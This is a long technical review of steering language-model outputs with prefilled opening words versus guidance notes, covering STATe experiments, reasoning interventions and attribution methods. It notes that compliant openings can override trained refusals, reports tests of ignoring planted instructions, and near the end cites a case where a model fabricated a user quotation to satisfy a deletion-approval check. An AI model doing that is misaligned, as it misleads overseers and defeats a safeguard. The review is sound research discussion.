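The text after the prefix is less certain. Suppose that, under an instruction not to use examples, only one reply in a thousand begins with "For example". Fixing that opening restricts the output to those rare replies, most of which probably go on to give an example. If the instruction is instead to write in French, the model can still switch to French after the two English words, although the English opening makes an English continuation more likely.

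The nearest evidence comes from openings that go against a model's training. A few words that begin a compliant reply can override a strong trained tendency to refuse. But the rare openings that Kim and No forced on math solutions barely reduced accuracy. A model can still do the rest of a task after an unlikely opening if the opening does not commit the text to something the task forbids.

A model may also respond to the contradiction by correcting itself, as in "For example, Kenya banned plastic bags, but you asked me not to give examples." The reply still contains the supplied words, so it still fails a check for examples. If the developer's program removes the prefix before showing the reply to a user, the correction will make little sense.

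## How reliably each method controls a step and the finished text

Bamberger and colleagues measured how often single claims and finished arguments from STATe had the properties its actions specified. They used prefixes for the structure of a claim and guidance for its subtopic, so the test shows how both methods perform in one system.

### Control within a claim

STATe wrote 1,000 arguments for a ban on single-use plastics, each built from three claims. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, answered two yes-or-no questions about every claim: whether it had the chosen structure, and whether it discussed the chosen subtopic. In a separate call, the judge received only the finished argument and answered seven more questions.

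The chosen structure was present in 99.7% of the 3,000 claims and the chosen subtopic in 87.8%. The margin of error is little more than a percentage point for either figure, so chance doesn't explain the gap. If failures were independent, all three claims in an argument would have the chosen structure 99% of the time and the chosen subtopic 68% of the time.

Bamberger and colleagues repeated the test on 500 arguments, replacing the ten subtopics written for the plastics debate with ten generic ones that suit almost any debate, such as justice and fairness or ethical principles. The table shows how often the judge found each property.

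| Property and where the judge looked | Plastics subtopics | Generic subtopics |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, in the claim | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| Subtopic, in the claim | 87.8% | 49.8% |
| Structure, in the finished argument | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| Subtopic, in the finished argument | 93.5% | 52.4% |

Changing the list of subtopics lowered adherence in the claims by 38 points, about three times the original gap between structure and subtopic. How reliably guidance works therefore depends heavily on what the notes specify.

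The plastics notes give the model much more help than the generic notes because they contain material for the claim. One includes the fact that global recycling rates remain below 10%, and another lists Rwanda, the EU and Kenya. The generic note on fairness is only an instruction to analyze whether outcomes, processes and distributions are fair to everyone involved, so the model has to work out what that means for plastics. The judge found the fairness subtopic in only 2.7% of the claims that were supposed to discuss it, compared with 75.3% for the failure of recycling, the plastics subtopic with the lowest rate.

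Some of the drop may come from the judge. Bamberger and colleagues note that broad themes overlap with much of what anyone would say about plastics, so they are harder both to follow and to verify. The researchers advise developers to use specific subtopics.

The structure score also fell, by 2.8 points, although every claim still opened with its prefix. Nearly 50 of the 1,500 claims in the generic test had the right opening words but failed the structure check, so the judge was checking for more than those words.

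### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Structure was easier to judge than subtopic. The judge's prompt gave the structure's name, its definition and the prefix the claim was supposed to start with, so a claim that opened with the expected prefix, such as "However", gave a strong hint that the answer was yes. For the subtopic question, the prompt included the guidance note, but a claim didn't have to repeat any of the note's wording, so the judge had to compare meanings.

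The properties also differ. A stock phrase can establish most of a structure, but the model has to keep to a subtopic for the rest of the claim.

The experiment used prefixes only for structures and notes only for subtopics, so no property was available through both methods. The 12-point gap could therefore come from the method, the property or the judge's prompt, and the data can't separate them.

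A better test would swap the methods. A note such as "I should give a concrete example" could request the example, and an opening such as "Microplastics" could set the subtopic, with both hidden from the judge. The test would also need unsteered claims to show how often each property appears anyway, since many claims about plastics probably mention harm to marine life without steering.

A developer who uses these ten prefixes in a similar task can expect the intended structure nearly every time. But the experiment doesn't show that the prefixes control structure better than guidance would.

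### The same request in the prompt and in the reasoning

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tests guiding a model with a first-person note that a program writes at the start of its reasoning. One test used about 500 prompts from IFEval, such as a request for an itinerary without commas. The researchers added a reminder of the requirements to the user's message, wrote it into the model's reasoning, or did both. For the itinerary, the reminder in the message was "Ensure the answer does not use any commas", and the note in the reasoning was "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The table shows the share of prompts for which the reply met every requirement, as checked by a program. The R1 models learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1.

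| Model | No reminder | In the prompt | In the reasoning | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 55.1% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 62.9% |
| R1-Qwen, 14 billion | 70.4% | 72.8% | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| R1-Qwen, 32 billion | 70.4% | 75.2% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 79.3% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| R1-Llama, 8 billion | 56.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| R1-Llama, 70 billion | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 82.4% |

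The reminder raised the score by an average of 3.9 points when placed in the prompt and 5.0 points when placed in the reasoning. Most of the benefit came from repeating the requirement, and moving the reminder into the reasoning added about one point, or five prompts. For the largest model, the reminder worked better in the prompt.

Two further tests gave similarly mixed results. In the first, models had to ignore an unrelated instruction planted in the data they were processing. A note in the reasoning did 3 to 4 points better than a reminder in the prompt on two models, equally well on a third, and 5 points worse on QwQ. In the second, the researchers asked models not to think too much about math problems. The two R1 models shortened their reasoning more when the request was in the reasoning, but QwQ shortened it more when the request was in the prompt.

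Combining the reminder in the prompt with the note in the model's reasoning gave the best result for every model in both tests. The 32-billion-parameter R1-Qwen ignored 46.2% of the planted instructions with the reminder alone, 50.2% with the note alone, and 66.4% with both.

The researchers attribute the note's effect to attention, because their attention maps showed that a model attended mostly to its own earlier reasoning, and little to the prompt, while it was reasoning. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since a note in the reasoning would then have worked better than a reminder in the prompt much more consistently than it did. In a test of refusing unsafe requests, they also found that a note had less effect in the middle or near the end of the reasoning than at the start. Changing the note from the first person to the second made little difference.

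### Adding opening words to an instruction

The notes in those tests asked for a property without showing it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested an opening that did both. They told six models which of 11 languages to reason in. In one condition, the models had only this instruction. In the other, the researchers also started the reasoning with a sentence in the required language, such as the French for "By request, I will start thinking in French". This sentence names the language, as guidance does, and supplies the first words in it, as a prefix does.

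The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, averaged over the languages. AIME is a difficult math competition, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MGSM contains grade-school math problems in several languages.

| Problems | Right language, instruction only | Right language, with the opening | Correct answers, instruction only | Correct answers, with the opening |
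|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| GPQA | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| MGSM | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |

On the AIME problems, the model nearly always reasoned in English when the instruction asked for French, and usually in Chinese when it asked for Japanese. The opening sentence almost eliminated such failures. Language-detection software checked the language, so the result doesn't depend on a judge that knew the answer. On the easier MGSM problems, the instruction alone was nearly enough.

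The fixed opening made the models reason in the requested language more reliably, but it also made their answers to the hard problems less accurate. At least part of this loss probably comes from the languages themselves, since the models were consistently more accurate when they reasoned in English.

Research on newer models helps explain why an instruction can fail where a few opening words succeed. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) gave models eight kinds of instruction about the form of their reasoning. Three required additions, such as a number before each sentence. Three specified a style: Spanish, capital letters, or leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The last two prohibited a particular word or first-person expressions.

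Qwen3-32B began its reasoning with "Okay" with a probability of 99.89% without an instruction and still 99.40% with one. Van Deventer and colleagues looked at four of the instructions for which a program could check each token. The instructions made compliant first tokens more likely, but the combined probability of those tokens stayed below 0.25% on average for each instruction. Nearly all failures on these four instructions began at the first token.

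The researchers then supplied between 1 and 64 opening tokens from reasoning that followed the instruction. A single token raised compliance substantially, and further tokens added less. Compliance was higher when the prompt also contained the instruction.

In another experiment, the researchers supplied no opening words and only banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first token. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's average compliance was 0.078 without the ban and 0.254 with it, while a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 0.029 without it and 0.225 with it. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt, with the ban still in place, raised the scores to 0.490 and 0.374. Part of a prefix's effect may therefore come from displacing the model's usual opening, whatever words replace it. The researchers could not set such a ban on GLM-5.2 through its online service, so they tried rejection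 sampling, but it was far too inefficient.

Opening words helped the models follow many of the instructions to add something or write in a certain style, but did little to make them omit a word. The model can continue the pattern of an opening in capitals, but an opening that lacks a forbidden word looks like any other text. These results are for the models' reasoning, where they follow instructions about form much less often than in their final answers. Instructions would fail less often in an ordinary reply, so opening words would improve it less.

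Opening words can't determine length. *s1* (2025) compares two ways of limiting how long a model reasons. Telling the model in the prompt how many tokens to use did not work well, because the models could not count tokens. When the program instead inserted text that ended the reasoning at the limit, no reasoning exceeded it. This method enforces a maximum, but it can cut the model off before it has solved the problem.

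### From the claims to the finished argument

The reader sees only the finished argument, which the model writes from the claims under a rule in the system prompt. Bamberger and colleagues tested three of the rule's four versions on 1,000 arguments each:

- The strict rule tells the model to copy the claims almost word for word, adding only a brief introduction or conclusion and short transitions.
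- The faithful rule allows light rephrasing but requires the model to keep every idea in its original order.
- The restructured rule allows the model to reword and reorganize the text as long as the ideas stay the same.

The prefix therefore guarantees the opening words of the claim, but whether those words stay in the finished text depends on an instruction. The table shows how often the judge found each property.

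| Property and where the judge looked | Strict | Faithful | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, in the claim | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Subtopic, in the claim | 87.8% | 74.4% | 86.4% |
| Structure, in the finished argument | 96.2% | 67.1% | 63.4% |
| Subtopic, in the finished argument | 93.5% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Claims in their original order | 87.9% | 64.7% | 80.0% |

Subtopics passed more often in the finished arguments than in the claims, even under the strict rule, which mostly copies the claims. This is possible because a claim passed only if it discussed its own subtopic, while an argument passed if the subtopic appeared anywhere in it. For example, if the first claim was supposed to be about future generations but discussed marine life instead, it failed, but the finished argument could still pass if the third claim mentioned future generations.

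Structure had the same advantage and still fell by about a third under the two looser rules, which protect ideas but allow the wording to change. "For example, California's ban on single-use plastics demonstrates" can become "California's ban demonstrates" without losing any information. The subtopic survives this edit because the rest of the sentence is about it, but the structure was marked only by "For example". A model may cut such phrases to make the text smoother, especially when three claims in a row begin with one. Reordering claims can also damage the structure, since a claim that begins with "However" has to follow something it contrasts with.

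The figures may exaggerate the loss because the judge's prompt for the finished argument also named each prefix. The shortened sentence about California still gives an example, but the judge might reject it because it lacks "For example". The test doesn't distinguish arguments that lost the structure from those that lost only its usual opening phrase.

The strict rule is also an instruction, and the model doesn't follow it perfectly. It sometimes adds concluding sentences that make the argument longer than intended. A developer who needs a guarantee that every prefix survives could have a program join the claims instead of the model, but the argument would probably read like a list of separate statements. Bamberger and colleagues say the prose may be stilted even under the strict rule.

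### Why the three rules did not line up

Control over structure weakened steadily from the strict rule to the faithful rule to the restructured one, as Bamberger and colleagues expected. They expected the same pattern for subtopics and order, but the faithful rule gave the least control over those.

Much of this difference was already present in the claims. Under the faithful rule, 74.4% of claims discussed their subtopic, at least 12 percentage points lower than under the other two rules, so the model had weaker material for the finished argument. This also lowered the order score, because an argument passed that check only if it contained the content of all three claims.

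It isn't clear why the claims were worse. The rule is in the system prompt from the beginning, so it could have influenced the model as it wrote them. The arguments may also have covered a different mix of subtopics, since the problem was concentrated in the subtopic about the failure of recycling. Bamberger and colleagues conclude that the difference between the faithful and restructured rules needs more investigation and possibly fine-tuning.

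The finished argument recovered more of the missing content under looser rules. Under the strict rule, 12.2% of claims missed their subtopic, but only 6.5% of subtopics were missing from the finished arguments, a net recovery of 47%. Net recovery was 60% under the faithful rule and 80% under the restructured rule. This is probably because the guidance notes remain in the context while the model writes the finished argument. If a claim didn't follow its note, the model can still use the note when it is free to rewrite the claim instead of having to copy it.

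The judge also seems to have treated the order check as mainly a question about subtopics. Under the restructured rule, 80.0% of arguments passed the check. That would be impossible if a pass required all three structures, because each structure was present in only 63.4% of arguments on average.

### Making several replies differ

In their other main experiment, Bamberger and colleagues tested whether steering makes a model's replies to the same request more varied. They reserved 90 of the 100 open-ended prompts in NoveltyBench for the final test and generated eight replies to each prompt with each method. The diversity score is the number of meaningfully different replies among the eight, as classified by a small model trained for that purpose. Another model scored the quality of the replies. STATe took only one reasoning step before each reply, so it did not use its search over longer sequences.

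STATe gave each of the eight branches a different action, which combined a personality trait with an audience age group. The prompts for some baselines included the full list of traits and age groups. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B at a temperature of 0.7.

| Method | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | 1.98 | 1.90 |
| Direct reply, actions listed in the prompt | 2.26 | 1.91 |
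| Reasoning before the reply | 2.59 | 2.31 |
| Reasoning before the reply, actions listed | 3.33 | 2.90 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 2.27 | 1.99 |
| Tree of Thoughts, actions listed | 2.76 | 2.32 |
| STATe | 4.57 | 3.52 |

STATe's diversity was 37% higher than the best baseline's, and its quality was 21% higher. It also had the highest diversity and quality scores for all seven models in the study, at every temperature. At the middle temperature, its diversity gain over the best baseline ranged from 5% for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model to the 37% for Qwen3-30B.

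The quality scores may partly reflect how few duplicates a set of replies contains. They rose with temperature for every model and method, although more random sampling doesn't normally improve individual replies, and diversity rose with temperature too.

Bamberger and colleagues credit the gain in diversity to enforcing the actions by prefilling them, rather than just including them in the context. But these actions consisted only of guidance, such as a note to use very simple words and short sentences for children, so the result can't show the value of fixed opening words.

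The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the assistant turn either, because STATe and the baselines also differed in how they selected actions. STATe's controller picked eight different actions and gave the model one at a time. A baseline model received the entire list and selected an action for each reply without access to its selections for the other seven.

Suppose a model with all 25 actions in its prompt picks its favorite 80% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. Eight replies would use 2.6 different actions on average, compared with eight under STATe. The replies would be less varied than STATe's even if the model perfectly followed every action it picked.

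A fairer baseline would put one assigned action in each of eight separate prompts. If its diversity came close to 4.57, assigning different actions would explain most of the gain, but if it stayed near 3.33, the position of the guidance would matter more. The IFEval results in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* make the first outcome more likely, since moving a reminder from the prompt into the reasoning changed little. But those models were following explicit requirements, and the experiment didn't measure how much their replies differed.

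## Which steering choice produced the result

Outcome attribution, which traces a result back to the steering choice that produced it, is difficult with ordinary sampling. If a developer samples 100 arguments for a ban on single-use plastics, the best may differ from the worst in subtopic, order, length and wording at once. The model makes these choices token by token and leaves no record of them, so the developer has to infer them from the finished texts.

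STATe logs the action its program picks for each claim, so a researcher can sort arguments by those actions without interpreting the text. The researcher can also request combinations of actions that the model would rarely produce unaided. The log shows only which action the program picked, and the resulting claim may not reflect it.

### Turning judgments into scores

Bamberger and colleagues used these logs to study what makes an argument effective. For each of five debate topics, they grew 20 search trees and kept 250 three-claim arguments from each tree, or 5,000 per topic. A judge model then compared 50,000 random pairs of arguments per topic, so each argument appeared in about 20 comparisons. The judge was GPT-5-mini for three topics, a Gemini model for one and Claude Haiku 4.5 for one.

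A Bradley–Terry model turns the wins and losses into a score b for each argument, chosen to fit

P(i beats j) = e^bᵢ / (e^bᵢ + e^bⱼ)

An argument that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the comparisons between them, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. The researchers rescaled the scores to have the same spread and tried to predict them from the action logs.

### Five regressions

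Suppose an argument makes three claims. The first opens with "If" and is about future generations, the second opens with "For example" and is about existing bans, and the third opens with "Therefore" and is about the failure of recycling. The table shows how each of the five regressions represents this argument. All five also use its length in characters.

| Regression | Features besides length | In the example |
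|---|---|---|
| M0 | None | None |
| M1a | Structures present | "If", "For example", "Therefore" |
| M1b | Subtopics present | Future generations, existing bans, recycling |
| M1c | Structures and subtopics present | All six of the above |
| M2: position | Each structure and subtopic at its step | "Therefore" at step 3, recycling at step 3, and four more |
| M2: interaction | Structure and subtopic used in the same step | "For example" with existing bans at step 2, and two more |
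| M2: order | Structures or subtopics in consecutive steps | "If" at step 1 followed by "For example" at step 2, and three more |

Suppose a second argument has the same length and the same three claims in reverse order. M1c has to predict the same score for both arguments because they contain the same actions. M2 can predict different scores. With made-up coefficients of −0.3 for "Therefore" at step 1, +0.2 for "Therefore" at step 3 and +0.1 for "If" followed by "For example" at the start, it would predict +0.3 for the first argument and −0.3 for the second.

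With ten structures, ten subtopics and three steps, M2 has up to 60 position features, 300 interactions and 400 order features. The researchers fitted each regression on 60% of the arguments, or 3,000. With so many features, an ordinary regression could fit accidents in the data, so they used LASSO for M2, which picks the coefficients β that minimize

(1/2N) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + α Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here Yᵢ is the score of argument i, xᵢ holds its features and N is the number of arguments. The first term penalizes prediction errors, and the second penalizes large coefficients. A feature that barely improves the predictions gets a coefficient of exactly zero. The researchers set α, the strength of the second penalty, by cross-validation within the training data.

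They then predicted the scores of the other 2,000 arguments. R² is the share of the variation in those scores that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score. The table shows R² under the strict rule, which keeps the claims almost word for word.

| Topic | M0 | M1a | M1b | M1c | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
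| Ban on single-use plastics | 0.478 | 0.539 | 0.627 | 0.697 | 0.760 |
| Minimum age for social media | 0.613 | 0.669 | 0.695 | 0.748 | 0.771 |
| Universal basic income | 0.536 | 0.618 | 0.644 | 0.732 | 0.790 |
| Abolishing standardized tests | 0.536 | 0.666 | 0.569 | 0.681 | 0.802 |
| Tax on meat | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.641 | 0.684 | 0.726 |

M2 did best on every topic, with an R² between 0.726 and 0.802. Its advantage over M1c ranged from 0.023 for social media to 0.121 for standardized tests. That advantage combines position, interaction and order, so it doesn't show how much order contributes by itself.

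Under the restructured rule, which allows rewriting, M2 lost most of its advantage. For plastics, R² was 0.200 for length, 0.611 for the subtopics present and 0.614 for M2. Basic income was a partial exception, with 0.772 for subtopics and 0.799 for M2. The rewriting probably explains the loss, because the judge scored only the finished argument, and by then the model had often removed the opening phrases and could have moved the claims.

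### Sequences that nobody had tried

The 5,000 plastics arguments covered at most half a percent of the million possible sequences. Bamberger and colleagues used M2 to predict a score for every sequence, then picked the 50 with the highest predicted scores among those absent from the data. They forced STATe to follow each sequence exactly and generated five arguments from each.

The researchers compared the resulting 250 targeted arguments with three other sets: arguments from random unseen sequences, arguments that used only the three subtopics M1b rated highest with everything else random, and the top 5% of the original arguments. Because the judge favored long arguments, they paired each targeted argument with one from the other set that differed in length by at most five characters, and dropped those without a match. The table shows how often the targeted arguments won.

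| Opponent | Strict | Faithful | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random unseen sequences | 78.7% | 73.2% | 81.0% |
| Three best subtopics | 63.3% | 61.4% | 67.2% |
| Original top 5% | 68.0% | 35.7% | 30.7% |

The wins over random sequences show that M2 learned something that carries over to new text. Under the strict rule, the targeted arguments also beat the best of the originals. Under the two looser rules, the targeted arguments lost to the best originals about two times in three, but Bamberger and colleagues would have expected them to win less than 5% of the time if the rankings had not carried over at all.

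The length matching weakens the comparison with the top 5%. The best original arguments tended to be long, and only 102 of the 250 had a match under the strict rule. The result is therefore weak evidence about the longest originals, which may have been the strongest.

The comparison with the three best subtopics is also weaker than it seems. As described, the filter allows a sequence to repeat a subtopic, and only 6 of the 27 ways to assign three subtopics to three steps use all of them. M1b would score those six higher if all three subtopics raise the predicted score. A stricter test would have used M1b's highest-ranked sequences, as the researchers did for M2. The weak comparison may be why the targeted arguments won 67.2% of the time under the restructured rule, even though M2 predicted scores hardly better than M1b there.

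### Whether the judge agrees with people

All of these scores depend on judge models. Bamberger and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's judgments with those of 288 people in the United States. Each person read ten of 50 pairs of arguments about plastics and picked the more persuasive argument in each pair.

The judge agreed with the human majority on 72% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Two people who read the same pair agreed only 56% of the time, so persuasiveness is partly a matter of taste. In 84.1% of comparisons, the judge matched the other participants at least as well as an individual person did. Picking the same argument as the person counts as doing equally well, and about 65% of the human choices were with the majority, so even a judge that flipped a coin would score about 67%.

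GPT-5-mini therefore predicts human preferences better than chance, at least on plastics. The study did not cover the other topics or the other two judges. It measured which argument people preferred, not whether either argument changed their minds.

### Length and shared claims

Length alone gives an R² of 0.478 on plastics and up to 0.632 on other topics, so the judge's preference for longer text accounts for much of what the regressions predict. Bamberger and colleagues include length in every regression to separate its effect from that of the actions, but the separation can't be complete. If some actions produce longer claims, the regression attributes part of their effect to length. Length also varied for reasons unrelated to the actions, since the model sometimes added a conclusion of its own.

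The way the researchers split the data also helps M2. They assigned individual arguments at random to the training and test sets, so arguments from the same tree could land in both. These arguments often share their first claim, word for word. If that claim is well written, M2's coefficients for the claim's actions can partly reflect the quality of the wording, and the same wording raises the scores of test arguments that share the claim. R² therefore measures prediction within these 20 trees. Fitting the regressions on 12 trees and testing them on the other eight would show how well they predict arguments from new trees. The targeted arguments partly address this problem, because the model wrote them from scratch.

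### Why the results are associations

The most serious problem is that the search chose actions based on the text already written, which Bamberger and colleagues call sequential confounding. In their argument experiment, the evaluator did most of the selection by choosing which combinations of text and action to keep.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead. Suppose half of all first claims are strong and lead to a final score of 7, and the other half are weak and lead to a score of 4, regardless of the second action. Suppose also that the search keeps "For example" as the second action after 80% of the strong claims and 20% of the weak ones, and keeps "Moreover" after the rest.

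| Second action | Follows a strong claim | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| "For example", chosen by the search | 80% | 6.4 |
| "Moreover", chosen by the search | 20% | 4.6 |
| "For example", assigned at random | 50% | 5.5 |
| "Moreover", assigned at random | 50% | 5.5 |

"For example" appears to add 1.8 points but has no effect. Including the first action in the regression, as M2 does, wouldn't remove the bias, because two claims that both open with "If" can differ in quality. A regression could remove it only if it included everything about the earlier text that affected both the choice of action and the final score.

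If the program chose the action at each step at random, regardless of the claims so far, strong and weak first claims would be equally common before every second action, apart from chance. A difference in average scores would then estimate the effect of the action. Bamberger and colleagues propose random assignment as future work, and STATe can already force a given action. The program would also have to stop discarding low-scoring branches, because that would reintroduce selection based on the evaluator's scores.

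Such an experiment can estimate average effects but can't test every sequence. With 1,000 random arguments, each of the ten structures would appear about 100 times at step 2. The estimated difference between two structures would have a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations, so the experiment would probably miss effects much smaller than 0.3 standard deviations. The estimate would also include the action's effects on later steps, such as a third claim that is better because it builds on the second.

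### One prefix or several instructions

Prefixes suit this kind of experiment because each step has one prefix from a short list, anyone can see which one was used, and every claim in the "However" group begins with "However". But the measured effect applies only to the prefixes tested, so an experiment with "Therefore" doesn't show what "Because" would do, even though both can introduce causal reasoning.

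A program can assign a single guidance note at random just as easily, but the model may not follow it. The experiment then measures the effect of asking for a property, which can differ a lot from the effect of the property itself. For example, the model almost never followed STATe's generic note about fairness, so comparing arguments with and without that note would provide little evidence about whether appeals to fairness persuade. If a note raises the average score across all claims by 0.1 and the model follows it in half of them, its effect on that half is about 0.2, assuming it doesn't affect the others.

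Several instructions in one context are harder to separate because they all act on the same text. A full factorial experiment tests every combination, so k instructions need 2ᵏ prompts, and ten need 1,024. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, ran a large experiment of this type on a very small task. Before the question "3+2=", they put any subset of ten solved examples, half of which were wrong, and at most one of seven other texts, mostly instructions, for a total of 8,192 prompts.

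Regressions on the parts of the prompt explained 72% of the variation in performance for Mistral-7B and 77% for gpt-oss-20b. Wrong examples made both models less likely to answer correctly. The instructions had inconsistent effects, and helpful and misleading ones did not reliably have opposite effects. No prompt contained more than one of these instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how they affect each other.

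Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent, including a planning instruction, access to tools and a prompt to reflect on each step. The agent answered questions that require several facts and was scored from 0 to 1 on overlap with the correct answer. The table shows the effect of adding the reflection prompt to two versions of an agent based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

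| Agent before the addition | Effect in a single run | Effect averaged over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.284 to 0.212 | 0.233 to 0.193 |
| Tools and structured reasoning | 0.217 to 0.271 | 0.215 to 0.220 |

In the single run, the same prompt clearly hurt one agent and helped the other. Over ten runs, it still hurt the first but made almost no difference to the second, so some of the apparent reversal was noise. A regression with one fixed effect per component explained 92% of the variation across the 32 combinations, and adding an effect for every pair worsened its predictions for left-out combinations. A developer could have ignored most interactions here, but Liu needed the full experiment to show this.

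Testing only some of the combinations takes less work. *TCARD* (2026) describes an experiment with 15 short instructions, where each prompt contains exactly three. There are 455 possible prompts, but the design uses only 21, so each instruction appears in about four. This can be enough to estimate the 15 instructions' separate effects, but not the 105 possible interactions between pairs as well, because there are far more interactions than prompts.

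### Removing one instruction at a time

The easiest test is to delete one part of the context and measure what changes. *ContextCite*, a 2024 method, formalized the general problem of tracing a response back to parts of its context. It deletes many different subsets of the context and fits a regression to the results, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) describe in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*.

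*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses a simpler method, leave-one-out scoring, to find which earlier steps of an AI agent's work led to a given action. The same formula can score instructions. The program keeps the reply y fixed and computes its probability twice, once with the full context τ and once with part cᵢ removed:

sᵢ = (1/n) log p(y | τ) − (1/n) log p(y | τ without cᵢ)

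Dividing by n, the number of tokens in the reply, gives an average per token. A high score means the reply would have been much less likely without that part.

Suppose the prompt about plastics contains instruction A, "support the argument with a concrete example", and instruction B, "describe what happened in a country with a ban". The model replies with an argument about Rwanda. The table gives invented values for the reply's average log-probability per token.

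| Instructions in the context | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|
| A and B | −1.10 |
| A only | −1.12 |
| B only | −1.15 |
| Neither | −1.60 |

Removing A lowers the average from −1.10 to −1.15, so A scores 0.05. Removing B lowers it to −1.12, so B scores 0.02. Removing both lowers it by 0.50, which means that each token was typically about 1.65 times as likely with the instructions as without them. The individual scores understate the instructions' effect because either one is enough to produce the reply without the other.

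Trinh and colleagues distinguish necessary parts, whose removal makes the answer wrong, from sufficient parts, which can produce the right answer without the rest. In the example, each instruction is close to sufficient, but neither is necessary. Leave-one-out scoring detects only necessary parts.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit more evenly. An instruction's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every possible order of adding the instructions. A adds 0.48 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, for an average of 0.265. B adds 0.45 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, for an average of 0.235. The two values add up to the full 0.50. But the calculation needs all four rows of the table, and the number of rows doubles with each additional instruction.

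Redundancy also affects real prompts. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a long description of a person's behavior and replaced the sentence that seemed most responsible for a good answer with neutral text of the same length. It found no clear effect across 16 cases, which fits the fact that such descriptions express the same pattern in several places. However, it picked the sentences by word overlap and may have missed the important ones. Some of the measured differences also came from variation between runs, which occurred even at a temperature of zero.

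A part can also score near zero because the model would have produced the same reply without it. Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods on models before and after training them on the material in the context. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the rankings from before and after training agreed only weakly, at 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Weak agreement is a failure if the goal is to find the passage that supports an answer. For steering, a low score may be correct, since an instruction to give an example makes no difference to a model that always gives one.

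A developer who can't see the model's token probabilities can't use leave-one-out scoring, but can remove an instruction, generate new replies and count how often the result changes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compares a model's behavior with and without a change to its prompt, then tests whether the model can predict the difference. In one example, the change was a misleading statement added to a math problem. GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten, but both had predicted that their answers would stay the same. Running the prompt without an instruction is therefore a more reliable way to find out whether it mattered than asking the model.

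## Who wrote the words: supplied and generated text

A developer can determine what a reply says without writing any of it, so knowing who wrote the words isn't enough to establish who is responsible for the content. The table shows three kinds of text, each produced once with a prefix and once with an instruction.

| Text | Prefix from the developer | Instruction from the developer |
|---|---|---|
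| Refusal | "I can't help with that, because" | Decline all questions about tax |
| Stated preference | "I prefer blockbuster games, because" | Say that you prefer blockbuster games |
| Persuasive claim | "Evidence shows that" | Support the claim with evidence |

With the prefix, the developer wrote the refusal and the model wrote only the reason for it. The model could not choose to answer, even though its reason reads like the explanation of a choice. With the instruction, the model generated every word, although the developer still decided that it should refuse. The model could have answered the tax question anyway, so its refusal at least shows that it followed the instruction.

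Neither version of the preference shows which games the model would pick without steering. The instructed version is more misleading to someone who sees only the reply, because the model wrote all of it and the instruction may be in a hidden system prompt.

In the persuasive claim, the prefix supplies three words, and the model generates any statistic that follows. Even if the model invents the statistic, the developer committed the sentence to citing evidence without knowing whether any existed, and the instruction has the same flaw. The share of supplied words is therefore a poor measure of responsibility. A more useful test is what each party could foresee and control. In both versions, the developer chose the steering and could have checked the statistic before publishing it.

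Authorship is even harder to assign when the model copies supplied text. In STATe, the program supplies "For example" at the start of a claim. The model then copies the claim into the finished argument and generates the phrase again, so strictly speaking, the model wrote the phrase in the version people read. A developer needs a log of what the program supplied to tell where a phrase came from.

Models can also falsely attribute words to a person. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 met the requirement with a quotation that the user had never written.

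### The same tokens give the same continuation

A model keeps no separate record of which tokens it sampled, which limits what it can know about its own authorship:

1. The model's next-token probabilities depend on the tokens in its context, whoever wrote them.
2. The model therefore computes the same continuation for sampled and supplied text, including the same answer if someone asks who wrote it.
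3. So it can recognize an insertion only from the text, when the words are unlikely or out of style for it.

The first two steps hold for ordinary generation, apart from tiny rounding differences, as long as the two contexts match token for token. The contexts may differ if the tokenizer splits the supplied text differently, or if the service has removed the reasoning that came before a reply the model generated.

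Probability theory gives the last step an exact form. Let π be the share of replies in which someone supplies the opening, q(f) the probability that this person picks the opening f, and p(f | x) the probability that the model would produce it unaided. Then

P(supplied | f, x) = πq(f) / (πq(f) + (1 − π)p(f | x))

Suppose a developer supplies the opening in half of all replies and always uses the same one. If the model would begin 2% of its own replies that way, a reply with that opening has a 98% chance of being one where the developer supplied it. If the model would begin 65% of its own replies that way, the chance is only 61%. No detector that has only the text can do better on average. A detector will also wrongly flag some rare openings that the model sampled itself.

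### Changing the verdict without changing the text

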